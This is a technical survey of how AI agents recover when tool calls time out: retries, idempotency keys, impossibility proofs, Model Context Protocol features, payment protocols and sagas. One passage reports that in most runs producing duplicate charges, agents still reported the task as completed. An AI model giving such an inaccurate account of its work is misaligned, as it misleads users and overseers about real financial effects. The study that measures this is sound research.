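# Unknown outcomes, retries and recovery when AI agents act over unreliable networks

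## What an agent knows when a request gets no answer

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do and other software does it, usually over a network. Agents renew subscriptions, send email, open support tickets and deploy code. Networks lose messages, so an agent will sometimes send a request and get no reply. It must then choose its next step without knowing whether the action happened. Engineers who build distributed systems (programs spread over several machines) faced this problem decades before language models existed. Their remedies are good, but most require support from the service that receives the request, and an agent's tools often provide little.

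*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) introduces its test of how agents recover from faults with the example of a 1,200-dollar subscription renewal. The model writes a tool call, which is a request to a payment program to renew subscription sub_99 for that amount. The agent runtime, the software around the model, sends the call, keeps a record of it and restarts the agent after a failure. The charge to the customer's card is a side effect, a change that the call makes in the world outside the agent. If the payment company charges the card but its reply never arrives, the runtime eventually stops waiting and passes the model a timeout error. A standard retry loop then sends the call again, and the customer pays 2,400 dollars in total. A rule of never retrying is no better, because the first request may have been lost before it reached the payment company, in which case nobody has paid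 and the subscription lapses.

### Five possible outcomes

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) distinguishes five states that the world may be in after such a call. The renewal illustrates four of them below. The other, partial completion, needs a request with several parts, so its example is a batch of customers.

| Outcome | What the service did | What the runtime receives | Effect of sending the request again, unprotected |
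|---|---|---|---|
| Not executed | Nothing, and it never will | Timeout | One charge, as intended |
| Lost acknowledgement | Charged the card, but the reply went missing | Timeout | Two charges |
| Late commit | Nothing yet; the request is still in flight and will take effect later | Timeout | Two charges |
| Partial completion | Charged some customers in the batch | Timeout | A second charge for those customers |
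| Redelivery | Charged the card twice, because the network delivered one request twice | Success | No error, so no retry; two charges already stand |

For a single charge, a timeout looks the same whether the request never ran, ran without a reply reaching the caller, or is still in flight. It shows only that the caller's time limit passed and contains no information from the service. Li formally defines two outcomes *s* and *s′* as observation-equivalent for a response *o* if P(*o* | *s*) = P(*o* | *s′*) and if every query made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result under both. Li also checked that models find no hidden clue. In matched pairs of simulated runs that differed only in whether the timed-out request had taken effect, the model's first action afterwards was the same in 87% of pairs, compared with 82% for two independent runs of an identical situation.

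The agent can resolve some of this uncertainty with a read-back, a query made after a failure to see whether the effect is there. If the charge appears in the list of charges, the agent knows it went through. A read-back can also show which customers in a half-finished batch have paid. An empty list is less conclusive. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) points out that "not found" fits a request that has failed for good, one that is still running, and one that has finished but is not yet visible because the service updates its lists with a delay. An unprotected second request leaves one effect in the first case and two in each of the others, while giving up leaves none in the first case and one in each of the others. A repeat leaves exactly one effect in all three cases only if the service can match it to the original, for instance through an idempotency key, an identifier sent with the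 request.

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) hold that an effect either occurred or did not, and that "unknown" describes only what the runtime knows. A late commit complicates this slightly, because the charge has not occurred at the moment of the timeout but will occur later. They describe the error that each response to an unknown outcome risks. Resending a payment may pay an invoice twice, assuming it went through may complete an unpaid order, and refunding it may return money that never moved. In classical transaction processing, the participants run a recovery protocol that resolves the doubt. An outside company's tool runs no such protocol, so the outcome stays unknown until the tool offers some way to find out or to repeat the request safely.

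Current interfaces document this ambiguity but mostly leave the caller to resolve it. The framework gRPC, which programs use to call one another, has an error for an expired deadline, and gRPC's *Status Codes* warns that a client may get this error even if the operation succeeded. Other gRPC documentation explains that client and server judge success independently and may reach different conclusions. The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the specification for a widely used interface between agents and tools, asks the client to cancel a request that times out, stop waiting, and ignore any later response. But the cancellation may arrive after the work has finished, and a server that cannot cancel the request may ignore it. The client therefore still doesn't know whether a cancelled charge went through. A late "success" response would provide the missing evidence, so a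 careful runtime would at least record it.

### Delivery and effect

The usual way of describing these failures goes back to early work on remote procedure calls, in which a program calls a procedure on another machine almost as if it were local. In 1984 Birrell and Nelson, in *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls*, described a system they had built at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. If a call returned, the procedure had run exactly once. If the caller got an exception, the procedure had run once or not at all, and "the user is not told which".

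The sending machine repeated each packet until it received an acknowledgement, so the network could deliver the same call several times. To make sure the procedure still ran only once, every call carried an identifier made up of the machine, the calling process and a sequence number. The receiving machine kept a table of the last sequence number it had acted on for each process, and discarded as a repeat any call packet whose number was no higher than the one in the table.

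Under at-least-once delivery, the sender repeats a request until it gets an acknowledgement. The request gets through if the recipient is reachable at all, but it may arrive more than once. Under at-most-once delivery, the recipient acts on a request once or not at all, either because the sender never repeats it or because the recipient discards repeats. Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide* describes remote calls with at-least-once semantics, which rely on the procedures being idempotent, meaning that they have the same effect whether they run once or several times. Liskov, Shrira and Wroclawski built at-most-once calls in which the recipient can detect duplicates even when it has stored nothing about the sender. Their method assumes loosely synchronised clocks.

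The customer with the subscription wants an exactly-once effect, which is not quite either of these. It means that the required side effect happened once, however many requests the runtime sent. Sah and colleagues therefore separately count the requests sent, the changes that the service made durable, and the results that the task called for. Three requests may produce one charge if the service discards repeats, while a single request that the network delivers twice may produce two. If the service makes one charge but to the wrong subscription, the change is durable and the task is still not done.

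Calls in Birrell and Nelson's 1984 system had no time limit. The caller's machine kept probing the other machine and waited for as long as the probes got answers, so an unknown outcome arose only after a crash or a breakdown in communication. Agent runtimes normally do set time limits (the Model Context Protocol advises a maximum in every case), so a slow service is enough to leave the outcome unknown. The 1984 system's protection against repeats covered only the packets of a single call. If a program got an exception and called the procedure again, that was a new call with a new sequence number, and the other machine would run it.

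### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

The harm from a wrong guess depends on whether anyone can repair it afterwards, and Sah and colleagues classify effects on that basis. A reversible effect can be undone completely. For example, an agent that has moved a meeting in its user's private calendar from three o'clock to four can move it back. A later action can offset a compensable effect but not erase it. A refund returns the 1,200 dollars, but the charge still happened, so Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. No available action can undo an irreversible effect, such as an email that the recipient has already read.

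Whether an action can be undone depends on its terms and timing as much as on its type. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a travel budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total is over budget, so the runtime abandons the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the money spent on it is lost. In another of their examples, a supplier acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it, and the withdrawal doesn't undo what the supplier has already done. An action that is safe to repeat may also be impossible to undo. Deleting a file twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but the file may be permanently lost.

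Compensation also depends on knowing whether a step took effect, which a timeout leaves uncertain. A saga splits a long task into steps, each with a compensating action that the runtime can run if a later step fails. But a refund, for example, is only correct if the charge went through.

### Resending and regenerating a request

Most of the above would apply to any program that calls a payment service, but agents often retry differently. Ordinary software keeps the request it sent and sends the same one again after a failure. In an agent, the runtime often hands the error to the model, which writes a new request that may have different wording, a different amount or a different key. Trofimov and Novikov note that re-issuing an operation in this way can produce a different effect rather than a duplicate. For example, a customer may receive a second email that differs from the first. A service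 that looks for exact repeats won't recognize the changed request as a retry.

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications that agents operate by writing code. They found 1,897 blocks of code that had failed after issuing at least one call to change something. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued those calls again. In one task, a model made thirteen calls in all, creating copies of the same address under new names. Comparing the full contents would not have caught the copies because the names differed. They also ran a small pilot in which a model had to label each operation with an identifier of its own choosing. After a failure, the model tended to give the same operation a new identifier, so a repeat would look like a new operation.

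How often models do this is less clear. The pilot had 17 episodes and one fairly small model. Trofimov and Novikov also cite a study called Rubicon, in which the agent wrote a new key in 29 of 66 recoveries. In late-commit retries where the first request had carried a key, Li's agents kept the key 432 times and changed it twice, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end. The set-ups may explain part of the gap, since Li's agents still had the failed call in their conversation, while Rubicon concerns recovery from crashes. Even a low rate is a problem for a runtime, because a changed key does not protect against duplicating the original request.

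Retries can also happen below the model, where it cannot see them. Many client libraries, the ready-made code that a runtime uses to talk to a service, resend failed requests automatically. Li imitated common defaults with a layer that retried timeouts and server errors up to three times. The share of faulty runs in which every required effect happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the layer turned each lost acknowledgement into a duplicate before the model could check whether the first request had worked. The agent's own account also reveals little about duplicates. In Li's main experiment, 90% of the 1,279 runs that produced a duplicate ended with the agent reporting the task as completed.

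Several different kinds of evidence bear on how to handle unanswered requests. Proofs establish what a retry policy can or cannot guarantee, given assumptions about the network and the service that a real service may not meet. Crash tests stop an actual runtime partway and count the effects outside it, which can expose faults missing from the runtime's own records. In *Resume Means Resume* (2026), for example, the agent framework CrewAI repeated a completed step after a restart. Its internal counter showed the correct total, and only the external ledger recorded the second effect. Such results apply only to the version and crash points tested. Prototype systems show that a mechanism can work and how much overhead it adds, mostly on tools their builders picked. Experiments with failing tools measure how models behave after a fault, but the experimenters decide how often faults occur. Recorded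 runs contain failures that nobody planted, although AppWorld's customers and shops are simulated. Incident reports come from real services but cover only what somebody noticed and chose to publish. Rules and arguments about human oversight are not measurements, and they matter most for irreversible effects, where someone has to decide before the request is sent.

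## Proofs about retrying, and the idempotency keys that satisfy them

The Two Generals problem, the best-known impossibility result about unreliable messages, shows that two parties cannot guarantee they will act together if any message between them may be lost. People sometimes cite it as proof that an agent cannot charge a card exactly once over a network, but it does not prove that. In the problem, two generals camp on opposite hills with an enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack and lose if only one does, and they can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published an early version in 1975, with gangsters instead of generals, and Jim Gray gave it its military form in 1978.

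No finite exchange of messages lets both generals attack safely. If some plans did, one of them would lead to a joint attack with the fewest delivered messages. The general who sends the last message in that plan gets no reply, and so has to attack whether or not it arrives. The other general then has to attack even if it doesn't arrive, because otherwise the sender would attack alone. The plan would therefore work without its last message, which contradicts the assumption that it needed the fewest. The argument doesn't rule out a plan with no messages, in which both generals attack without having agreed on anything.

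An agent renewing a subscription has an easier problem than the generals because it needs only one reply, and the payment company can charge the card without knowing whether that reply arrived. If each round trip independently has a 90% chance of success, three attempts all fail one time in a thousand, and an agent that keeps trying will eventually get a reply. No fixed deadline guarantees one, but a late reply about a subscription does little harm, whereas a late attack loses the battle. Retrying is therefore enough to get a reply, and the remaining problem is to make the repeated requests harmless.

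The two generals problem still affects one part of the solution. A service that remembers past requests to recognize repeats must eventually forget them, but it can't be sure that the caller received the final reply. Pat Helland's 2012 essay *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition* makes the general point that nobody can guarantee delivery of the last message in a dialogue between services. Services therefore use some other rule, usually a timer, to decide when to forget, and a badly chosen rule can allow duplicates again.

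### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued in 1984 that a communication system cannot fully provide certain functions by itself, because only the applications at its two ends have the necessary knowledge. One of their examples was suppressing duplicates. A network can discard a packet that arrives twice but, like Birrell and Nelson's system, it can't tell that a request is a duplicate if the application itself sent it again. Saltzer and colleagues also observed that an acknowledgement from the network is of limited use, because it shows only that a message reached the other machine, and the sender usually wants to know whether that machine acted on it.

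An agent's request may pass through a tool server, an HTTP library and a load balancer before it reaches the payment company. Only the runtime can identify two calls as attempts at the same renewal, and only the company knows whether it has charged the card. An identifier that links the two calls must therefore reach the company from the runtime unchanged. If the tool server instead creates a new key for every call it receives, that key prevents duplicate charges from the tool server's own retries. But when the runtime calls the tool again, the company receives a different key and charges the card again.

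Safe retries depend on both the provider and the caller. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a runtime can't make up for a missing record at the provider by saving its own request locally. Munjal puts it more bluntly in conference slides: "Idempotency is enforced server-side — or it doesn't exist." Munjal adds that the caller must create the key before the first attempt and reuse it on every retry.

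### Why checking before retrying is not enough

Li proves that reading back after a timeout and resending only if the effect is missing cannot work in general when a request may commit arbitrarily late. The proof concerns a write that is not idempotent and accepts no idempotency key. Let *t*₀ be the time of the timeout and λ the read lag, so that a query at time *t* shows only effects that committed before *t* − λ. The proof compares a world W_absent, where the original request never runs, with a world W_late, where it commits at *t*₀ + δ. The recovery policy may wait, query and resend in any pattern, but each action can depend only on what the agent has observed.

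**Proposition 1.** If a policy always completes the task in W_absent within time *T* of the timeout, it always produces a duplicate in W_late when δ > *T* + λ.

*Proof.* In W_absent, only a resend can complete the task, so the policy resends no later than *t*₀ + *T*. In W_late, no query can reveal the original before *t*₀ + δ + λ, which is later still. Up to the moment of the resend, the policy has therefore observed exactly the same things in both worlds, and it resends in W_late too. That request takes effect, and so does the original when it lands. ∎

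The condition on δ is stricter than the argument needs, since δ > *T* would be enough. The same reasoning also covers policies that sometimes give up. If a policy completes the task in W_absent with probability *q*, it resends with the same probability in W_late, so it creates a duplicate there with probability at least *q*. Making such a policy more cautious reduces duplicates in W_late but leaves more renewals unpaid in W_absent.

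Suppose the runtime sends the subscription request at 0 seconds and times out at 30. At 35 seconds it reads the list of charges and finds it empty, which is accurate because no charge exists yet. At 36 seconds it resends the request, and the company charges 1,200 dollars. The original request, delayed in a queue, arrives at 90 seconds, and the company charges another 1,200. Here δ is 60 seconds, but the runtime resent the request only 6 seconds after the timeout. A more capable model would do no better under the same policy, because nothing it could observe at 36 seconds distinguishes a delayed request from a lost one.

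A policy can avoid the proposition's limit only if it has evidence that differs between the cases. A status query that returned "still processing" would be enough, and so would a payment company employee who could check the queue.

### What a known time limit buys

The proof depends on δ having no known upper limit. Suppose the company guarantees that a request takes effect within 120 seconds of being sent or not at all, and that its list of charges is never more than 20 seconds out of date. The runtime can wait until just over 140 seconds after sending the request, then read the list. If the charge is there, the runtime stops; if it isn't, the original request can no longer take effect, so resending is safe. In Li's notation, if Δ is the limit on the time in flight after the timeout, the runtime waits until *t*₀ + Δ + λ before reading the list.

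In the example, this takes more than two minutes for each unanswered write, and the wait starts again if the resend also times out. Zhu and colleagues add that a limit for the first request may not hold for later attempts, so the runtime needs a separate limit for those. Otherwise it may determine that nothing is pending when its own retry still is.

The limit has to come from the service, because if delays have a long tail, any waiting time the runtime picks will be too short for some requests. According to Li, few interfaces document such a limit. A service could create one by accepting an expiry time with each request and checking that time when it commits the charge. Checking on arrival would be weaker, because the request might still wait in an internal queue after passing the check.

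### Resending under one key

With an idempotency key, an agent can retry a request without first finding out what happened to the earlier attempt. Li's second proposition applies to a service that carries out the request under each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch from where it stopped, under the same key.

**Proposition 2.** With such a service, resending under the same key until an acknowledgement arrives produces each required effect exactly once in all five outcome states.

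*Proof.* Every copy of the request carries the same key, including a copy still in flight and any copy that the network delivers twice. At most one execution therefore has an effect. The runtime keeps sending until it gets an acknowledgement, so at least one execution takes place. ∎

With an idempotency key, the earlier timeline ends in a single charge, and the read-back at 35 seconds is unnecessary. The runtime sends the renewal with key K at 0 seconds, times out at 30 and resends with K at 36. The company has no record of K, so it charges 1,200 dollars and stores K along with its reply. When the original request arrives at 90 seconds, the company finds K, charges nothing and returns the stored reply on a connection the runtime is no longer listening to.

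Several conditions are easy to miss. The first request must carry the key, because redelivery causes no error that would prompt the runtime to add one later. An acknowledgement must mean that the effect happened, not just that the service received the request or stored an error. Replies must eventually get through. The service must also keep the key for longer than any copy of the request can survive, because it would treat a copy that arrives after the record is gone as a new request.

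This last condition also depends on time. Under the waiting policy, the agent must know how late a request can commit before it can act at all. With a key, the agent can resend immediately, but the service must keep its record of the key for long enough. That is usually much easier to arrange, because storing a short record for a day takes few resources, while an agent that waited a day after every timeout would be useless.

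### How a service handles a key

A service that honours keys does roughly the following:

1. It combines the key with the caller's account and looks for a matching record.
2. If there is none, it inserts a record marked "running", with a fingerprint of the request's parameters. A uniqueness rule in the database ensures that only one of two simultaneous copies can do this.
3. It makes the change and stores the reply under the key in a single transaction, so that the database saves both or neither.
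4. It sends the reply.
5. If the key comes in again, it compares the parameters and either returns the stored reply, reports that the first request is still running, or refuses a request that differs.
6. After a stated period it deletes the record.

Step 3 is the essential one. If the service made the charge first and then stored the key, a crash between the two would leave a charge with no record, and the next retry would charge again. If it marked the key as completed first, a crash would leave a record with no charge, and the agent would get confirmation of a payment that never happened. Munjal's slides state the same rule, that the effect and the key commit together.

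The key and the effect can be saved in a single transaction only when both live in the same database. A payment company that requests money from a bank is itself calling over an unreliable network, so it may not learn whether its request succeeded. It needs to save a stable key for the bank before sending the request, and resend with the same key after a crash. If the last system in the chain doesn't recognize repeats, as with some old mail servers, a key table in front of it makes duplicates less likely but can't rule them out.

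The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has been working on a common header for sending keys over HTTP. Under the current draft, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a service that requires a key should return error 400 if a request lacks one. If a repeat arrives while the original request is still running, the service should return error 409, and the client can retry the same request unchanged later. A client that mistook the 409 for a failure might start cleaning up after work that was about to succeed.

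A service should answer 422 if a known key arrives with different contents, which it can detect with a checksum of the whole request or of selected fields. This check matters more for agents than for ordinary programs, since a model that rewrites its request may change the amount while keeping the key. The refusal prevents a second charge, but the agent could easily mishandle the error. Under the draft, clients must correct a request before retrying it after a 422. The safe correction is to restore the original parameters. A model might instead make up a new key, which the service would accept, and the customer would be charged twice.

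The response a service should return when a client retries a completed request is not yet settled. The previous draft of *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) called for the result of the earlier operation, whether success or error. The October 2026 draft calls for a response "consistent with the request being completed according to the user's intent", and Jena and colleagues list this wording as open for discussion.

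Stripe, a payment company whose keys served as a model for many others, shows why that matters. According to its documentation, Stripe stores the status code and body of the first response under a key, including 500 server errors, and returns them to every repeat. If the first attempt ended in a 500, an agent that keeps resending under the same key gets the same 500 each time. It won't charge the customer twice, but it may never complete the renewal, and it still has to find out whether the failed attempt moved any money. Proposition 2 rules this case out by assuming that the runtime eventually gets a real acknowledgement.

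A stored success can also mislead. Zhu and colleagues note that the reply to a repeated request may describe a past result without showing that the goal is met now. For example, if someone at the company refunds the renewal at noon, a repeated request at one o'clock still returns the morning's confirmation.

### When a service forgets

Stripe's documentation says it may remove keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and that it treats a request reusing a removed key as new. That is long enough for a program that retries for a few minutes. But an agent may time out on a Friday afternoon, ask a person for advice and get an answer on Monday. If it then resends the request with Friday's key, it can charge the card a second time. According to Zhu and colleagues, an expired key never justifies a retry, so by Monday the runtime has to treat the payment like one without a key.

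RIFL, which Lee, Park and colleagues built for the storage system RAMCloud and presented in 2015, handles forgetting more safely. Every request carries a client number and a sequence number. When a server carries out a request, it atomically saves the change together with a completion record, which contains the request's identifier and result. If the stored object later moves to another server, the record moves with it, so a retry can still find the record.

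Each RIFL request also lists the earlier replies its client has received, so servers can delete the records for those replies. If a late copy of one of those old requests arrives, the server recognizes from its sequence number that it is stale and rejects it. Each client also holds a lease that it must renew. When the lease expires, servers may delete all the client's records, and they refuse its old requests from then on. A RIFL server therefore rejects a late copy of a request whose record it has deleted, whereas a service with Stripe's rule would run it. RIFL added 530 nanoseconds, or about 4%, to a durable write that took 13.5 microseconds without it.

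RIFL requires clients and servers to run the same protocol, and an agent calling an outside company's tool can't count on that. A service on the open web could get part of the benefit by putting a creation time in its keys and rejecting keys that are too old. The IETF draft permits services to require time-based keys so they can delete expired ones, and says services should publish their expiry rules.

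In his essay, Helland also raises a difficulty at the start of an exchange. A large service runs on many machines, and a retry may reach a different one from the original request. The machines must therefore share their key records or route each key to the same place. According to the Model Context Protocol project's release announcement, the protocol itself has not needed shared storage since July 2026 to let any copy of a tool server handle any request. But a tool that promises to recognize repeated charges still needs storage that all its copies can access.

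### Conditional writes, natural keys and hashes

A service can also recognize repeats without a special key. In a conditional write, the caller names the version of the record it expects to change, such as "set the plan to annual if the record is still at version 7". In the timeline above, the resend at 36 seconds would move the record to version 8, and the service would refuse the original at 90 seconds. The version check also catches changes by other people. After a lost acknowledgement, though, the agent's own repeat fails the check, and the agent has to read the record to see whether its first request or somebody else had already changed it.

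Plain idempotent writes are weaker than this. HTTP defines PUT (which replaces a record) and DELETE as idempotent, but not POST or PATCH. Idempotence only makes it safe to repeat a write if no other write happens in between. Suppose an agent sets a price to 10 dollars, times out, and then sets it to 12 on new instructions. If the first request arrives last, the price ends up wrong at 10, even though both writes were idempotent. A version number would have let the server reject the late request.

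A natural key is a fact from the task itself that can occur only once, such as "the November 2026 invoice for sub_99". If the payment company's database permits only one charge for that invoice, repeated requests can't create a second one, even if the model words them differently or two agents send them. The protection lasts as long as the charge stays in the database. Many actions have no natural key, however. A customer may well want to buy the same train ticket twice, or open two support tickets on the same day.

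When an operation has no natural key, one can be computed from the request. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), Mansoor, Phadke and Rana build a key as *k* = hash(agent identifier, action type, contents, time bucket) and pass it with every attempt at the same logical operation. The runtime has to compute this key once and store it, because the model may reword the request after an error. Any change to the input changes the hash completely, so if the runtime recomputes the key when "Renewal for November" becomes "November renewal", the service receives an unrelated key and charges a second time.

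If the key's time bucket lasts 60 seconds, a resend 36 seconds after the original falls into the next bucket 60% of the time and gets a new key. With one-hour buckets this happens only 1% of the time, but the customer can't deliberately make the same purchase twice within the same bucket.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a compromise in which each tool specifies which input fields determine its key. A ticketing tool could use the customer and the category and ignore the free text, which the model is most likely to reword. By default, the tool returns the earlier result for any request that repeats a key within 24 hours. The paper says this eliminates a whole class of errors, which seems too strong. If the model changes one of the chosen fields, the tool treats the duplicate as a new request, and if the same customer has two separate outages in a day, the second may never get a ticket.

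| Method | What identifies a repeat | If the model rewords the request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored key | An identifier that the runtime created before the first attempt | The service still recognizes it, and may refuse the changed contents | The service must support keys and remember them for long enough |
| Recomputed hash | Identical contents | The service sees a new request | It confuses intended repeats with retries |
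| Conditional write | The version of the record | The service refuses it once the first has taken effect | It works only for changes to an existing record |
| Natural key | A fact such as an invoice number | The service still recognizes it | Many actions have no such fact |

An agent's retries are most reliable when the runtime stores the original request with its key and resends both unchanged, without asking the model to write the request again. Li similarly recommends that the runtime fix one key per intended action and override any new key from the model. It is hard to decide whether a reworded call is a retry or a new action. The runtime can largely avoid this question by settling every unknown outcome before letting the model make another call of the same kind, although the agent then has to wait.

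### What the Model Context Protocol promises

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool server attach hints to each tool. The idempotent hint means that a client can call the tool again with the same arguments without any further effect, and the destructive hint means that the tool may delete or overwrite something. According to an MCP post from March 2026, a client should assume by default that a tool without hints may be destructive and is not safe to repeat.

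The hints are optional, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The March post distinguishes hints from contracts and advises developers to use enforced controls for anything that must be true. Even an accurate idempotent hint covers only repeated calls with the same arguments, so it offers no protection when the model has changed them. It also doesn't show whether the tool accepts an idempotency key.

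The protocol's standard tool call has no field for an idempotency key. MarlzRana's *wip* (2026), a draft change to the specification proposed in March 2026, would have added one so that clients could send the same key again after a timeout, but it was closed without being adopted. None of the four annotation proposals that a Model Context Protocol working group listed in spring 2026 appears from its title to be about keys. A tool can still take a key as an ordinary argument, and its server can pass the key on to the payment company. But then each tool has its own convention, and a general-purpose runtime can't determine which argument to keep the same when it retries.

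Every MCP request carries an identifier, but it can't serve as an idempotency key, as the protocol version dated 28 July 2026 makes explicit. In the previous version, a client could reconnect to an interrupted stream of replies and ask for the messages it had missed, which is what an agent needs after a lost acknowledgement. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removes this feature. If the stream breaks, the request is now lost, and the client must send it again as a new request with a new identifier. Resending a weather query is harmless, but resending a charge without a key, like the resend at 36 seconds, risks charging twice.

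Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server must also treat a closed stream as a cancellation, even if the connection simply broke, and should stop work "as soon as practical". Because there is no time limit, a client can't be sure the work has stopped, however long it waits.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an optional extension, provides a better mechanism for long-running operations. It lets a server answer a tool call with a task identifier, which the client can use to check whether the work is in progress, completed, failed or cancelled. The server must save the task durably before it returns the identifier, and clients should save the identifier so that they can resume after a crash. Once the client has the identifier, it can recover from a lost reply by asking again, but this doesn't help if the lost reply is the one carrying the identifier.

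However, the server creates the identifier and sends it in the first reply, so a client that never receives that reply can't look up the task. *MCP's New Tasks Primitive Formalizes the Handoff Problem*, in the newsletter TinyFish, pointed out this problem in an earlier version of the feature, and the redesign has not fixed it. The redesign also removed the request that listed a client's tasks, which might have helped the client find a lost one. Letting the client choose the identifier would solve the problem, since the identifier could also serve as an idempotency key. The client learns no more about the outcome by cancelling a task than by cancelling an ordinary request.

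One pattern in the specification comes closer to a solution, although it has a different purpose. Tools that need to keep state between calls can return a handle, such as the number of a new shopping basket, which the model includes in later calls. If the reply with the basket number is lost, the agent can safely create another basket, because the first is left empty. The agent then makes the purchase by asking to "check out basket 17", and a shop that lets each basket check out only once can use the basket number as the idempotency key.

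*The Protocol Learned to Stop and Ask*, from the newsletter TinyFish, quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". It connects this to another July change, under which the server returns a question when a tool needs more information partway through, and the client resends the original call with the answer. Clients therefore repeat calls even when nothing has failed. A tool that made a change before asking its question would have to recognize the second call as a continuation.

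### Web standards and payments

The IETF header is still a draft. Version 8 appeared on 22 October 2026, six months after version 7 expired, and will expire in April 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The working group intends the header to become a standard, but even then a client could not assume that an unfamiliar service supports it. The draft states this, and requires services that support the header to publish their rules.

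Jena and colleagues list nine organizations and projects that use a header with this name, including Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay. Another ten do the same thing differently. PayPal, for example, has its own header, and Square puts the key in the request body. Most of the names on both lists are payment or banking companies. The draft warns that nobody has checked the entries and that the list is not a catalogue.

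Payment protocols designed for agents also vary. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in September 2025, defines an Idempotency-Key header for checkout requests, so a runtime can apply Proposition 2 almost directly if the merchant implements the header properly. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, released the same month, centres on signed mandates that show what the user authorized. A mandate is good evidence in a dispute about whether the agent was allowed to buy something, but it prevents a double charge only if somebody records that it has been used.

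In the original scheme for Ethereum-type networks in x402, a protocol Coinbase introduced in 2025 for digital currency payments, the payer signs an authorization that contains a random number and an expiry time. The currency's own program marks the number as used when it moves the money, and rejects any authorization that has expired or whose number has already been used. The number works as an idempotency key, recorded atomically with the payment, and the expiry time limits how late the payment can commit. After the expiry time, an agent can check the public ledger to find out definitively whether the payment went through. The agent can still pay twice if it signs a new authorization after a timeout instead of resending the old one. The scheme covers only the payment, so the seller may still have delivered the goods twice or not at all.

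### How often the assumptions hold

The two propositions are correct, but they contain no frequencies. Proposition 1 shows that a late commit defeats a policy of checking and retrying, but not whether one request in a hundred commits late or one in a million. Li's experiments used delays of 90 seconds and of 40 seconds to two hours, but Li chose those values and describes the range as a modelling choice. Operators of real services could measure how long requests stay in flight after callers give up, and a published limit would help every agent that calls those services.

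There is also little evidence on how many tools accept keys. In Li's simulated services, two of eleven non-idempotent ways of writing data accept a key. Li thinks that share is, if anything, higher than in many real interfaces, but this is an informed guess, not a survey result. The March post on MCP hints reports that many servers ship without hints and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults, but it gives no counts. It also doesn't report how often existing hints are accurate, which would require testing each tool.

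The most important assumption is that the service records the key and the effect together, but customers can't confirm this from the documentation. A service that saves one after the other works correctly until it crashes between the two saves, and the interface and documented promises would look the same to a customer either way.

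## Formal work on sagas and compensation

An idempotency key makes a single request safe to repeat. But many of an agent's tasks need several requests to different companies, and a later request can fail permanently after earlier ones have succeeded. If an agent has booked a flight and then finds the hotel full, repeating requests won't help, so it has to find another hotel or cancel the flight.

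A single database avoids this problem by putting all the changes in one transaction. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes the usual method. The database logs how to undo and redo each change and locks the affected records so that no other transaction can use them until this one ends. Locks work well for short transactions. According to Gray, the largest airlines and banks of the time had about 100 transactions active at any instant, each lasting a second or two. If transactions lasted for days, thousands would run at once. The frequency of deadlocks, in which transactions wait for each other's locks, rises with the square of the number of transactions running and the fourth power of their size. A task in which an agent waits overnight for its user's approval would be a very long transaction, and an airline is unlikely to let an outside program lock its seats for that long.

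### Steps and compensations

The saga gives up the long lock. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed writing a long transaction as a sequence of short ones, which other people's transactions can run between. The steps are T₁ to Tₙ, and each takes effect as soon as it finishes. Every step except the last has a compensation, C₁ to Cₙ₋₁. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

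- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ
- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁, for some *j* from 0 to *n* − 1

The last step needs no compensation because the saga is complete once it succeeds.

Compensations usually run in reverse because later steps build on earlier ones. In *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, Colombo and Pace describe a bookshop that takes books out of stock, packs them while charging the customer, and then arranges a courier. If no courier is available, the shop unpacks the books and refunds the customer before returning the books to stock. If the unpacking fails, the shop shouldn't increase the stock count, since the books are still in a parcel.

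Running the compensations is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the runtime continues towards the original goal. After a crash, it loads its latest save-point, a stored copy of the task's progress, and runs the remaining steps. If it crashed after a step took effect but before saving that progress, it will run the step again, so forward recovery still depends on idempotency keys. A runtime can also combine the two methods. For example, if the hotel is full, it can keep the flight, return to the save-point after the flight booking and try another hotel.

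A saga gives up isolation, the property that nobody else sees a transaction's intermediate state. While the agent looks for a hotel, another customer may find the flight full and take a train. If the agent then cancels its booking, the seat becomes free, but the other customer has already bought a train ticket.

### Gray's protected and real actions

Gray had described compensating transactions six years before the saga paper. He sorted actions by whether they must be undone if a transaction fails, and whether they can be. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as ordinary database updates, can and must be undone. Real actions, such as dispensing cash, cannot be undone. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Compensating Transactions*, gives the example of firing a missile.

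In Gray's design, the system writes real actions to a log and performs them only after the transaction commits. Sending an email is a real action in Gray's sense. Each logged action has a sequence number, so the system can restart after a crash partway through the list and discard duplicates. This design is an early form of the staged effect.

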